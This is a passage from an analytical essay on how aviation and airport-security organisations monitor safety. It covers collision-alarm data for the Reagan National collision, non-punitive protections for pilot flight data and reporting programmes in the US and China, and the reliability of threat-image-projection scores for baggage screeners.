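| Accepted altitude error larger than the gap to the approach path | 100 feet, against 75 feet | Alarm from the chart alone |

The first alarm was the one that airlines and the FAA's data-sharing programme were best equipped to use, but it would have falsely reassured them. Reagan National ranked only 114th of 257 airports for its rate of these collision-avoidance instructions. The system does not issue them to an aircraft descending below about 900 feet, because too many would be unnecessary near the ground. The rate was therefore least informative where Route 4 passed under the approach. The system does give a simpler "traffic" warning at lower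 heights. Over four years, airliners' recorders stored 5,328 of these warnings caused by helicopters near the airport, but about half the airliners using the airport were not set up to record them.

The ground-based record of these instructions would also have misdirected an analyst. Over two years, receivers picked up 366 instructions within 10 nautical miles of the airport. Researchers could confidently identify the other aircraft in 123 cases, and 56 of those aircraft were helicopters. Nearly all the helicopters belonged to police or medical operators, not the Army.

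The alarm for aircraft within a mile of each other also fails, but because it would sound so often that reviewers would soon learn to dismiss it. It would have sounded for 15,214 of 944,179 airline flights (1.6%), or 13 times a day, and most of these encounters were legal and uneventful.

The alarms at 500 feet, or at 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 vertically, are much more practical. The second would have flagged 85 flights in 39 months, or about one in 11,000. (The NTSB's table gives the share as 0.004%, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%.) A small team could investigate each one properly. But nobody knew whether five encounters a month was unusual, because the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and so could not rank its airports. Someone who saw the figure in 2023 might have dismissed it because there had been no collision.

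That reply is weaker than it sounds, because seven years without a collision can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a rate as high as one every 2.3 years. If collisions happened at random at that rate, seven years would include about three on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e^−3, or about 5%. A longer collision-free record would be more reassuring if conditions had stayed the same, but traffic at the airport had been increasing.

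The altitude alarm would have been easy to justify because the 200-foot maximum came from the route chart. A 50% exceedance rate would have been a finding in itself, with no need to derive a limit statistically. The 10% threshold in the table is arbitrary, but any threshold up to nearly 50% would have produced the same result.

The last alarm is the best of them because it requires no flight data, only a chart, the angle of the glidepath and the Army's own standard for holding altitude. An annual review that compared these would have found the problem before any helicopter flew the route. It would probably also have flagged routes elsewhere that have never had a collision, including some that were safe enough in practice because controllers hold helicopters back when a jet is landing. Those false alarms are a real drawback, but each would have taken somebody an afternoon to examine.

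Averages for the whole airport would have been much less helpful, because only 6.57% of aircraft landing towards the north in 2024 used runway 33. An analyst would have had to look at that runway separately to see how dangerous it was when a helicopter passed beneath a landing aircraft.

The controllers' 2022 proposal is the strongest evidence that people could find this hazard in the records before the crash. The controllers used data that the FAA already had and named three places, and a collision happened at one of them within three years. One success is not enough to show that their method would work at other airports.

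### The recommendations and their status

The NTSB made 50 recommendations after the collision, and two of them deal directly with unused data. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB asks the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and create a public database of where these encounters happen (Recommendation A-26-37). It also asks the Army to set up an FDM programme for the helicopters it flies in American civil airspace (Recommendation A-26-45).

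In February 2026, Homendy told a Senate hearing that the FAA had started evaluating its data but had not developed "a simple definition of what a close call is", according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* (2026). The Army replied that it was committed to working with the NTSB but did not promise an FDM programme. The FAA said on 19 May that it had addressed several of the recommendations, planned to address several more by the end of the year and was evaluating the rest. It did not say which group A-26-37 belonged to.

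The NTSB's most recent statement, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026), is less optimistic. On 27 July, Homendy wrote that "we are no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps". She called for all 50 recommendations to be carried out and did not report progress on either of these two. According to Price, the Army's timetable for its wider safety management system runs until the end of 2030.

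The recommended public database would let airlines, helicopter operators and journalists see encounters that only the FAA could count before. The recommended FDM programme would show the Army when its helicopters fly too high. But neither recommendation specifies how many encounters or exceedances require action, or who must take it. The FAA already had enough data to find the danger on Route 4, and more data would not have made its managers answer the proposal they had heard to move the route.

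The FAA acted quickly after the collision. Within seven weeks it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts, and later it stopped controllers near busy airports from relying on visual separation between helicopters and airplanes. In February 2025 it began using AI tools to search for similar hotspots elsewhere. The FAA says this work led it to lower the traffic pattern at Van Nuys Airport in Los Angeles by 200 feet, because aircraft there were conflicting with arrivals at nearby Burbank. It tried the change during 2025, found that collision-avoidance alerts for Burbank arrivals had decreased, and made the change permanent in January 2026.

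FAA officials told CBS that close encounters with helicopters at Las Vegas had fallen by 30% within three weeks of a similar intervention. Three weeks is too short to rule out chance or a change in the weather, and the officials gave no counts.

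## What protection from punishment does to the data

Normal operations monitoring depends on people who could lose pay or their jobs over what the data contain. Airlines therefore usually give the data non-punitive status, a rule or agreement that nobody will use them to discipline the people they describe, with stated exceptions. Without this protection, the risk of punishment can distort the data. Crews may fly more carefully than usual while being observed, turn observers away, or say nothing about their mistakes. They may also fly to stay within the limits that the software checks, even when that is less safe.

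### What observers promise the crew

When Delta prepared its cockpit audit in 1994, the developers worried most that pilots would treat it as another check flight and act accordingly. According to Klinect and colleagues, pilots were told by letter that the audit was not a check and that all the data would go straight to the University of Texas. These assurances have since become LOSA rules. The forms identify nobody, and only the observer and the analysts should know who observed which flight. An outside body, or one person appointed jointly by management and the union, holds the data. Both sides sign an agreement not to use the data for discipline, and every pilot should receive a copy well before the audit starts. The LOSA Collaborative refuses to work for an airline without a signed agreement.

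These measures overlap on purpose. A manager who wanted to punish somebody would have to get the records from an outsider, would find no names in them, and would be breaking an agreement that the union could enforce.

Crews can also refuse an observer without giving a reason. Klinect and colleagues say that refusals are rare, but that an airline should suspend the audit immediately if there are many, because that means pilots don't trust it. They don't say how many is too many. Frequent refusals also make the results much less precise. Suppose 30% of the crews who accept an observer perform a checklist from memory. If one crew in ten refuses, the true share among all crews could be anywhere from 27% to 37%, depending on what the refusers do. If four in ten refuse, it could be anywhere from 18% to 58%.

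### Whether observed crews behave naturally

By 2003 observers had watched more than 2,200 flights, and the Collaborative knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over something an observer saw. The claim comes from the audit's developers, who may not have heard about every case. Even if no pilot was disciplined, that shows only that airlines kept their promise. A crew confident that it won't be punished can still take more care when a stranger is watching.

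Observers saw crews deliberately depart from standard operating procedures on about half the flights in the 2013 archive. Pilots trying to look good for an observer would presumably have avoided those departures first, so protection from punishment seems to work to a large extent. But nobody has measured how much the observer's presence still changes what crews do, so it is safest to treat the audit's error rates as minimums.

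Changes in pilots' trust between audits are a bigger problem for detecting drift than good behaviour under observation that stays constant. Klinect and colleagues expect pilots to relax once they have seen the results of a first audit and management's plans for using them. If they do, a second audit could record more errors even though the pilots' everyday flying has not changed. A bitter pay dispute between audits could have the opposite effect and produce an apparent improvement.

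An airline could measure part of the observer's effect on crews by comparing recorded data from flights with an observer on board and similar flights without one. LOSA forms leave out the flight number as a safeguard, so somebody would have to keep a separate list of the observed flights and give it only to the gatekeeper. The comparison would also miss how pilots check one another, which may well be what crews improve most when they are watched.

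### Who may know which crew it was

Because pilots can't switch off a recorder the way they can turn away an observer, FDM relies on limiting who can connect a flight with a name. The gatekeeper is the main safeguard, but CASA also recommends that operations managers see only data without identities, that everyone on the monitoring team sign a confidentiality agreement, and that the airline, as far as possible, permanently remove identities once it has finished the analysis. After an accident, the airline has to keep them until investigators have what they need. *Greater Leverage* (Rosenkrans, 2013) reports that operators in the business-jet programme sign a service agreement that bans using the programme's data to single out pilots.

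These limits should also make pilots less tempted to adjust their flying just to satisfy the monitoring criteria. A pilot who expects a confidential conversation has much less reason to cut the thrust just before 500 feet than one who expects a fine.

But removing identities makes it harder to detect a pilot's or crew's habits. If the company in NBAA's example had erased the names after a few weeks, its analyst might not have noticed that one pilot repeatedly dipped below the glidepath. An alarm for five incomplete control checks in a row would have caught the Bedford crew's habit, but it also needs a way to link one crew's flights. A permanent code for each pilot, which only the gatekeeper could decode, would preserve these patterns, although managers in a company with six pilots could probably guess whose code was whose.

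### What the law promises

Pilots and airlines have feared that the data would be used for FAA enforcement, released under the Freedom of Information Act, or obtained by lawyers for civil lawsuits, according to AVweb's *FOQA*. American law now protects them from enforcement and public release much better than from lawsuits.

Airlines and pilots' associations told the FAA that they would not continue with voluntary FDM unless the FAA wrote protection into its regulations. The FAA first proposed to give up only "punitive" enforcement and to keep the right to use the data for "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, and *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), which published the final rule (14 CFR 13.401), dropped the distinction. The rule made the FAA's promise not to use the data for enforcement legally binding for approved programmes, except for criminal or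 deliberate acts. In return, the airline gives the FAA summary statistics and reports its corrective actions. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline leaves a known safety problem uncorrected.

The rule restrains only the FAA, so an airline that suspends a pilot over an exceedance doesn't break it, though the airline may be breaking an agreement with the union. The FAA can still act on the same event if it learns of it another way, for example from an inspector who was there.

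Another set of regulations, Part 193, allows the FAA to protect voluntarily supplied information from public release. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) applies this protection to FDM data from approved programmes. Section 44735, which Congress added to *Title 49* of the U.S. Code in 2012, goes further by barring the FAA from publicly releasing data from FDM, LOSA and voluntary reports. Since 2024, it has also covered other federal agencies that receive the data from the FAA.

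Section 44735 restrains agencies but does not mention court orders to airlines, which are a real risk. In August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. A court later ordered Comair to release reports that its staff had filed voluntarily. According to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009), a federal judge upheld the order because Congress had the power to make such reports confidential and had never done so. Section 44735 became law in 2012, after this ruling.

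Elsewhere, the law builds on ICAO's standards. Annex 6, which made FDM an international standard, also requires programmes to be non-punitive and to protect the sources of their data, as Japan's Civil Aviation Bureau notes in *Guidelines for Implementing Flight Data Analysis Programmes* (2008). Australian law follows the broader principles for protecting safety data in Annex 19. EU Regulation 376/2014 protects people who report safety occurrences, and people mentioned in the reports, from being penalised by their employers.

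| Rule | Whom it restrains | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| US 14 CFR 13.401 | The FAA, from using FDM data in enforcement | Criminal or deliberate acts |
| US Part 193 and section 44735 | The FAA and, under section 44735, other federal agencies, from releasing data to the public | Under section 44735, data without identities |
| Australian rules based on Annex 19 | Airlines, from using safety data for discipline | Gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct; a pattern of similar conduct by one person |
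| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Employers and national authorities, from penalising people over what they report | Wilful misconduct; serious disregard of an obvious risk |

Drift can easily fall within the exceptions, even though they sound reasonable. Many of the shortcuts that LOSA observers record are deliberate, and the American rule doesn't define "deliberate". Read literally, the Australian exception for repeated conduct could cover the pilot who kept dipping below the glidepath without knowing it. CASA says that airlines very rarely need to identify a crew and take action against its members' wishes, but pilots still have to trust whoever interprets the exceptions.

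They also have to agree on what counts as punishment. CASA's guidance treats an action as corrective if its purpose is not punitive, even when it suspends a pilot's right to fly, but the pilot may still see the suspension as punishment.

### American pilots who stopped reporting

Disagreements of this kind closed several American reporting programmes in the 2000s. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) depends on the same promise, but instead of recordings it collects reports from pilots or other staff about their own mistakes. A committee from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept each report and what to do about it. Training and other corrections replace punishment, except in cases that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. American Airlines started the first programme in 1994, and by the end of 2008 there were nearly 170 at more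 than 70 operators.

Each programme expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it. The pilots' programme ended at Delta in December 2006 and lapsed at American, Comair and US Airways in late 2008. NBC DFW reported that the union at American accused the airline of disciplining captains for inadvertent lapses, and that the airline said it had wanted to keep the terms unchanged. American's programme ended during contract negotiations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008), so the dispute may not have been only about safety.

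*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, describes two underlying disagreements. Many pilots regarded extra check flights and simulator training as punishment, even when the committee intended them as correction. Pilots and airlines also disagreed about whether an airline could discipline someone for a reported event that it had learned about independently. FDM makes it more likely that the airline will learn about an event independently, because the recorder often has data on the event the pilot reported.

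The gaps were fairly short at most of these airlines. Delta agreed to reinstate its programme in January 2009, American restored its own in March, and US Airways had done so by May. According to a union memo reported by FlightGlobal, American's new agreement gave pilots the protection they needed and the airline the basic terms it required. But AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) reports that the union for Comair's mechanics withdrew them from their programme in 2010, and that its president said the members no longer had any faith that anyone would run it according to the regulations.

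These closures show that unions will give up a reporting programme over discipline, but not how much information the airlines lost. None of the accounts compares the number of reports before, during and after a closure. Some pilots may have reported instead to NASA's confidential system, which stayed open throughout. The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if the people who supplied it faced prosecution and penalties. AeroSafety World repeats the figure without giving a method, so the figure shows little more than how strongly safety specialists believe that punishment deters reporting.

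William Voss, then head of the Foundation, wanted to abolish the two-year renewal because it made the programmes too easy to derail. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the largest American pilots' union, was sceptical, arguing that the programmes depend on trust between particular people, who have to rebuild it when somebody new arrives. Kay's argument has some force, because a union's refusal to renew shows management that trust has been lost. Under a permanent programme, pilots who had lost trust could report less instead, and management might mistake the drop in reports for an improvement.

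### Chinese airlines that punished exceedances

China had far more recorded data than the United States and much less protection for pilots. In 1997 the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) ordered airlines to fit quick access recorders but let them decide how to use the data. By early 2009 more than 90% of Chinese airlines' aircraft had the recorders, according to *Fairly Disciplined* (Rosenkrans, 2009). Only 20 of the 68 larger American airlines had FDM programmes by then, compared with 12 airlines when the FAA adopted its protective rule in 2001. Legal protection alone had not made FDM spread quickly.

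Shanghai Airlines began using its flight data in 2000. Middle managers punished pilots for exceedances, and notices to the whole fleet named them. Fan Hai-xiang, who managed flight training at the airline, said that crews then told the analysts as little as possible, and that what the analysts did learn was often two or three weeks old. Captains also began to do more of the flying themselves, because the airline punished them for a first officer's mistakes too.

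That last reaction could make the figures look better while making the airline less safe. Suppose first officers have an exceedance on 4% of their landings and captains on 2%. If they share the landings equally, the overall rate is 3%. If captains take 80% of the landings, the rate falls to 2.4%, although nobody is flying better and the first officers are getting less practice.

The airline tried a new policy in 2005 and adopted it fully in 2006. Fan called it "conditional" non-punitive monitoring, since leniency depended on the crew reporting the event within 48 hours. An independent quality supervisor acted as gatekeeper, and pilots' representatives helped decide what counted as an exceedance. The rules for hard landings show how it worked. (An aircraft standing on the ground experiences 1 g, the ordinary force of gravity.)

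| Force at touchdown | Typical Chinese programme | Shanghai Airlines, if the crew reported in time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.4 g | Counselling | Used only to track trends, unless repeated within 12 months |
| 1.6 g | Fine, suspension or naming to the fleet, at managers' discretion | Counselling, with no names given to middle managers |
| 1.8 g | Same as above | Discipline, but no naming to the fleet unless the event recurred |
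| 2.0 g | Same as above | Suspension, retraining, naming and possibly a fine |

Some middle managers disliked losing their discretion. When the first notice without names appeared, the manager of the Boeing 737 fleets asked Fan who had made the mistake and said he would do nothing if the pilot belonged to somebody else's fleet. Fan wanted him to fix the problem in his own fleets without knowing the pilot's name.

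Crews filed four reports in 2004, 262 in 2005, 540 in 2006 and 716 in 2007. Fan said the rate of exceedances did not rise, so the increase must have come from pilots' greater willingness to report. This is the clearest measured change in any of these cases, but it is weaker evidence of trust than it looks because the recorder would reveal a hard landing anyway. A pilot who suspected one risked nothing by reporting it and could avoid a penalty, which may explain why many reports concerned events that turned out not to be exceedances.

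The subjects of the reports support this reading. 92% of them were about hard landings, steep banks, high descent rates, long landings and flap speeds, all of which the recorder can measure. Most of the increase therefore consisted of pilots telling the airline about things it could have found in its own data. The remaining 8%, about 120 reports in three years, included suggestions and anything else on pilots' minds, and was still far more than the four reports of all kinds in 2004. The airline also gained prompt explanations for events it had previously struggled to understand.

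Fan said captains had become comfortable letting first officers fly again. He gave no figures for this or for the exceedance rate, so it is hard to say how much the flying itself changed.

The Chinese evidence that pilots fly to the limits is mostly testimony. Frank Hankins, a Boeing training captain working in China, said that pressure from the "QAR police" (named after the quick access recorder) harmed crews' judgement. In *FOQA erroneous detections*, a forum post, a pilot using the pseudonym Dan Winterland wrote that some Chinese airlines docked pilots' pay over flight data. He said that crews knew the parameters and flew to them, and that nobody volunteered errors the data didn't capture, such as a wrong take-off calculation. One anonymous post is very weak evidence, though Soliday had feared the same reaction from American pilots. Recorded data could settle the question. If crews are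 flying to a limit, an unusual number of flights should fall just inside it, and the distribution should change when the airline moves the limit without telling them.

### What China's regulator did next

In 2003 the CAAC called on airlines to create non-punitive programmes. Six years later one of its officials, Fang Jun, acknowledged that some airlines still used the data mainly to punish pilots, and said airlines would be told in a forthcoming document to use the data only for safety.

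The regulator's later policy is harder to reconcile with that. The CAAC's *Strengthen Behavior and Discipline Construction of Aviation Safety Staff* (2021), a paper for a regional safety meeting, presents numerical assessments of pilots' behaviour and a list of misconduct as ways to build a "positive and just safety culture". It also lists "No-punishment" as a problem to correct, apparently meaning violations that go unpunished.

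The CAAC now holds much more data itself. In 2009 it did not pool airlines' recordings at its headquarters, but a later working paper for ICAO says it collects and analyses flight data from all fleets. AmCham China, the American chamber of commerce there, has published slides describing a central monitoring station and rules for investigating "red events". Wang, An and colleagues (2024), in *Refined evaluation model for pilot's individual exceedance risk based on QAR data*, propose a way to score each pilot's risk of exceedances. Such a score could be used to target extra training or penalties. Practice also varies between airlines. Xiamen Airlines, for example, tells staff they can report safety concerns without fear of retribution, according to IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice*.

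The CAAC reports that under its approach, events attributed to human factors in north-east China fell by 59% from the third quarter of 2020 to the fourth, with none in December. The paper gives no counts, traffic figures or explanation of how the regulator learned of the events. If it relied on reports, staff whose behaviour was under assessment had a good reason not to file any. A fall in recorded exceedances over the same months would be much more convincing.

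China's accident record is a more serious challenge to the view that punishment makes flying dangerous. By the end of 2020, its airlines had flown 89.43 million hours over more than ten years without a major accident. At the rate for the ten years to 2010, 0.097 per million hours, they would have had about nine. Chance can't explain that difference. A China Eastern Boeing 737 later crashed, in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. New aircraft, better training and stricter regulation may all have contributed to the earlier record, so it doesn't show that punishment helped, only that a country can punish pilots for exceedances and still have very few accidents. The Chinese cases support a narrower claim, that an airline which punishes its pilots learns less from them.

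### The objection to secrecy

Protection for pilots can also hide bad practice from regulators and the public. In January 2006 a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked their airline's ASAP committee to accept the accident into the programme, and it did. An FAA inspector complained. The FAA's representative on the committee, a former pilot for the airline, passed confidential information about the complaint to the airline.

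The inspector general's auditors wanted to know whether other programmes had accepted accidents, but the confidentiality rules prevented them from seeing the airlines' data, and the FAA had no national figures to give them. They also found that airlines reported the same problems, including altitude deviations and the use of checklists, and proposed the same remedies quarter after quarter. An outsider with access to the reports could have asked why the remedies weren't working.

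Defenders of protection answer with the idea of a just culture, in which staff usually escape punishment for honest mistakes but not for conduct beyond an agreed line. They argue that the public loses little when a pilot admits a mistake in confidence, because without the promise of protection nobody would have heard about it. The auditors pointed out that the same reasoning counts against accepting the El Paso accident into the programme. Investigators examine fatal accidents anyway, so the programme had nothing to gain by protecting the pilots. The auditors did not want a return to fines and penalties, but they warned against letting the programme become an automatic amnesty.

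It is hard to decide which conduct to protect. The FAA's guidance excluded "intentional disregard for safety" from ASAP without defining it, and the committee and the inspector disagreed about whether the El Paso pilots had shown it. One of only two examples in the guidance was a mechanic who knowingly used an unauthorised lubricant to avoid a delay. Shortcuts like this can become normal in a busy workshop, but a mechanic who has read the example is unlikely to report them.

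Safety data can be published without names. NASA's confidential reporting system removes identities from its reports and lets the public search them, and it passes reports of accidents to investigators instead of protecting them. Section 44735 also allows the FAA to release data without identities, but the airline's identity must be removed as well as the pilot's. The public can therefore learn that unstable approaches are common but not which airline has the most. The case for protecting a pilot who admits a mistake is much stronger than the case for protecting an airline from comparison with its competitors. Still, FDM is voluntary in the United States, and an airline that expected the FAA to publish its rates might stop collecting the data.

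## Test images in airport baggage screening

An aircraft's recorder shows when a pilot lands too fast. But when an airport security officer (a screener) overlooks a gun in a bag, nobody can find the mistake in the data afterwards, because the record shows only that the bag passed, as it would for a harmless bag.

Many airports measure whether screeners catch threats by placing known ones, called seeded test items, in the ordinary workload. In threat image projection, a computer adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. The airport knows which images contain an added threat, so it can count how many the screener finds.

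### From the image library to the score

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe the use of threat image projection at a European airport. The airport kept a library of about 1,000 threat images for each of its two types of X-ray machine. More than half showed bombs, and each object appeared in four images taken from different angles. The system added a threat image to the X-ray images of 2.9% of cabin bags, choosing the threat and its position at random.

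A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and a message immediately showed whether the threat was a test image. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without the image. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), a screener who failed to respond in time saw a message about the missed image. The system stored each hit or miss under the screener's user ID.

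Airports and regulators often add up the results every six months. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

### Ability to see a threat and willingness to stop a bag

The usual score is the hit rate (or catch rate), the share of threat-containing bags that the screener stops. A screener can reach 100% by stopping every bag, so the hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless bags that the screener stops.

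Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each bag gives the screener some amount of evidence of a threat, and that the screener stops the bag if the evidence passes a personal threshold. Bags with threats give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so some harmless bags look worse than some dangerous ones. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

- sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F)
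- the criterion is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0. Sensitivity measures how different the two kinds of bag look to the screener. The criterion measures where the screener sets the threshold, and a screener with a higher criterion is less willing to stop a bag.

Suppose a screener's hit rate falls from 80% to 60% while the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1%.

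| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −2.326 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| Criterion c | 0.40 | 1.04 |

By this measure the screener sees threats as well as before but has become less willing to stop a bag. The share of missed threats has doubled from 20% to 40%. But staff now search 10 of every 1,000 harmless bags by hand instead of 50, so the queue moves faster and the screener may appear to have improved.

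That conclusion holds only if d′ is a good measure of ability. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that it isn't for this task. They had 31 professional screeners inspect 128 images, telling them to decide normally on some and to stop bags more readily on others. The instruction should not have changed anyone's ability to see a threat, but d′ fell when the screeners stopped more bags.

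The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally among harmless and dangerous bags. It seems to vary more among dangerous ones, possibly because some threats are obvious and others barely visible. Sterchi and colleagues therefore recommend also calculating a measure that allows for this difference:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the spread of the evidence among harmless bags divided by its spread among dangerous ones. In a second experiment, with 124 screeners, s was estimated at 0.5. With that value, the example screener's measured ability drops from 2.10 to 1.79. Greater reluctance to flag bags would alone have lowered the hit rate to about 69%, so the remaining nine-point drop would be a real loss of ability.

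The airport that Buser and colleagues studied could not have made either calculation because its system recorded only total counts of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for ordinary breaches such as oversized liquids. Screeners of checked baggage are easier to measure because they don't work beside the bags, so the system can show them complete pre-recorded images, including some with no threat. For cabin bags, an airport could at least compare each screener's rate of stopping bags with the checkpoint's average.

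### Why screeners miss rare threats

People become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which about half the images contained a target and searches in which 30% or fewer did. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while d′ did not reliably change. If Sterchi and colleagues are right about d′, people may still have lost some ability to detect targets, as in the example above.

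The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so selective publication may have inflated the average. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

Most of these experiments put targets in 2% to 5% of images, far more often than bombs appear in luggage. Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets using data from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

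Professional training doesn't remove the effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which newly trained checkpoint screeners inspected five sets of bags. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

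Test images might help in the same way, because they make threats more common. Wolfe's group had earlier tried several remedies with untrained people, including having them work in pairs and making them answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and that they also increased false alarms.

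Feedback may also make the test images less effective. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more when people were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. At a checkpoint, a screener who clears a bag and sees no message learns that it contained no test image, and this happens hundreds of times for every missed test image.

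### Threats that nobody seeds

Adding test items helps people find the kinds of target that the test items resemble. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for the letters T and O among similar shapes. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target. When all the extra targets were Ts, people found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os, and the reverse happened when all the extra targets were Os.

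A possible explanation comes from another experiment, in which eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the more common test target. They also overlooked fewer targets of that kind. In a further experiment, detection of the more common type rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the less common type showed no clear improvement. Feedback wasn't essential to the effect, so the main cause was probably that people had come to expect the more common target.

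Letters are much simpler than luggage, and Becker and colleagues think a varied set of weapons might make people more alert to weapons in general. But if their result applies at checkpoints, test images improve detection of the threats in the library, and screeners miss unfamiliar threats as often as before. The hit rate on test images would then overstate how well screeners find a new kind of bomb. Hit rates on faults seeded in AI output could be misleading for the same reason.

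### Test images that are too easy

Screeners sometimes recognise a test image because it looks artificial. A bomb may appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 professional screeners inspected X-rays that included 600 test images from a working airport.

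Threats that passed through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to notice the threat before noticing the overlap. Odd angles, however, raised detection by about 6.5 percentage points. Nearly one image in six had an odd angle, so without this fault the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Uncluttered bags distort the score much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded them from the analysis, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag, so a score based on all bags is too high. The airport could put a larger share of its test threats in cluttered bags, which would also make artificial-looking images less common.

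### Scores compared with real objects

Airports also run covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared 1,184 such tests of bag screening with the same screeners' results on test images. Screeners found the real item 79% of the time, while the average hit rate on test images reached about 90% in the later years.

Screeners who scored higher on test images also found more real items in covert tests. A score one standard deviation above average was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores came from the six months on either side of each covert test, so the result does not strictly show that they predict later performance. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another. Still, this is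 the best evidence that test-image scores reflect screeners' ability to find real items. The scores can help rank screeners, but a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

Covert tests don't give the true figure either, because their results depend on how well the testers hide the item. At this airport, the odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of those in the easiest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%. Good Morning America reported that lawmakers called the results of one round of American undercover tests poor, though a source said they were better than two years earlier.

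Airports also need covert tests because test images can't assess hand searches or pat-downs. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as test images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no test image. They would then relax when a real bomb was most likely.

### Judging one screener

The average screener at this airport saw 345 test images in six months, or about 58 a month. Suppose a screener's true hit rate is 90% and the airport requires 80%. The screener would have about a 1% chance of scoring below 80% in any given month, and about a 12% chance of doing so at least once in a year. A screener whose true rate has slipped to 75% would still pass in about 18% of months.

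These chances matter in the United States, where, as Becker and colleagues note, screeners whose monthly score is too low must attend remedial training. Buser and colleagues measured the problem with a statistic called reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences instead of chance. To find it, they split each screener's results into two halves and checked how closely the halves agreed. They also confirmed a standard formula for how reliability grows with the number of images:

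r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original set and r₂ is the reliability of a set k times as large. In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable for comparing groups. The formula gives about 0.59 for 58 images, so roughly 40% of the differences between screeners in a single month would be due to chance.

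Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, for decisions that affect an individual. By the last half-year, it took 324 images to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% of screeners had seen fewer. Nobody had seen the 728 needed for 0.9. An airport that penalised screeners over these scores would often have punished them for bad luck. It would also have given them a reason to stop more harmless bags, much as some pilots reportedly flew with the recorder in mind.

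### Following a whole airport over time

The same data are much better for detecting drift across an airport. If 400 screeners each see 58 images a month, the airport has about 23,000 results, and chance would typically move a 90% hit rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The airport could therefore notice a one-point decline within a month.

An airport that uses hit rates on test images to detect drift needs to know that the test has stayed equally hard. Hit rates rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. The airport they studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year, but a screener with the average workload who stayed for all four years could still have seen many of the objects about five times.

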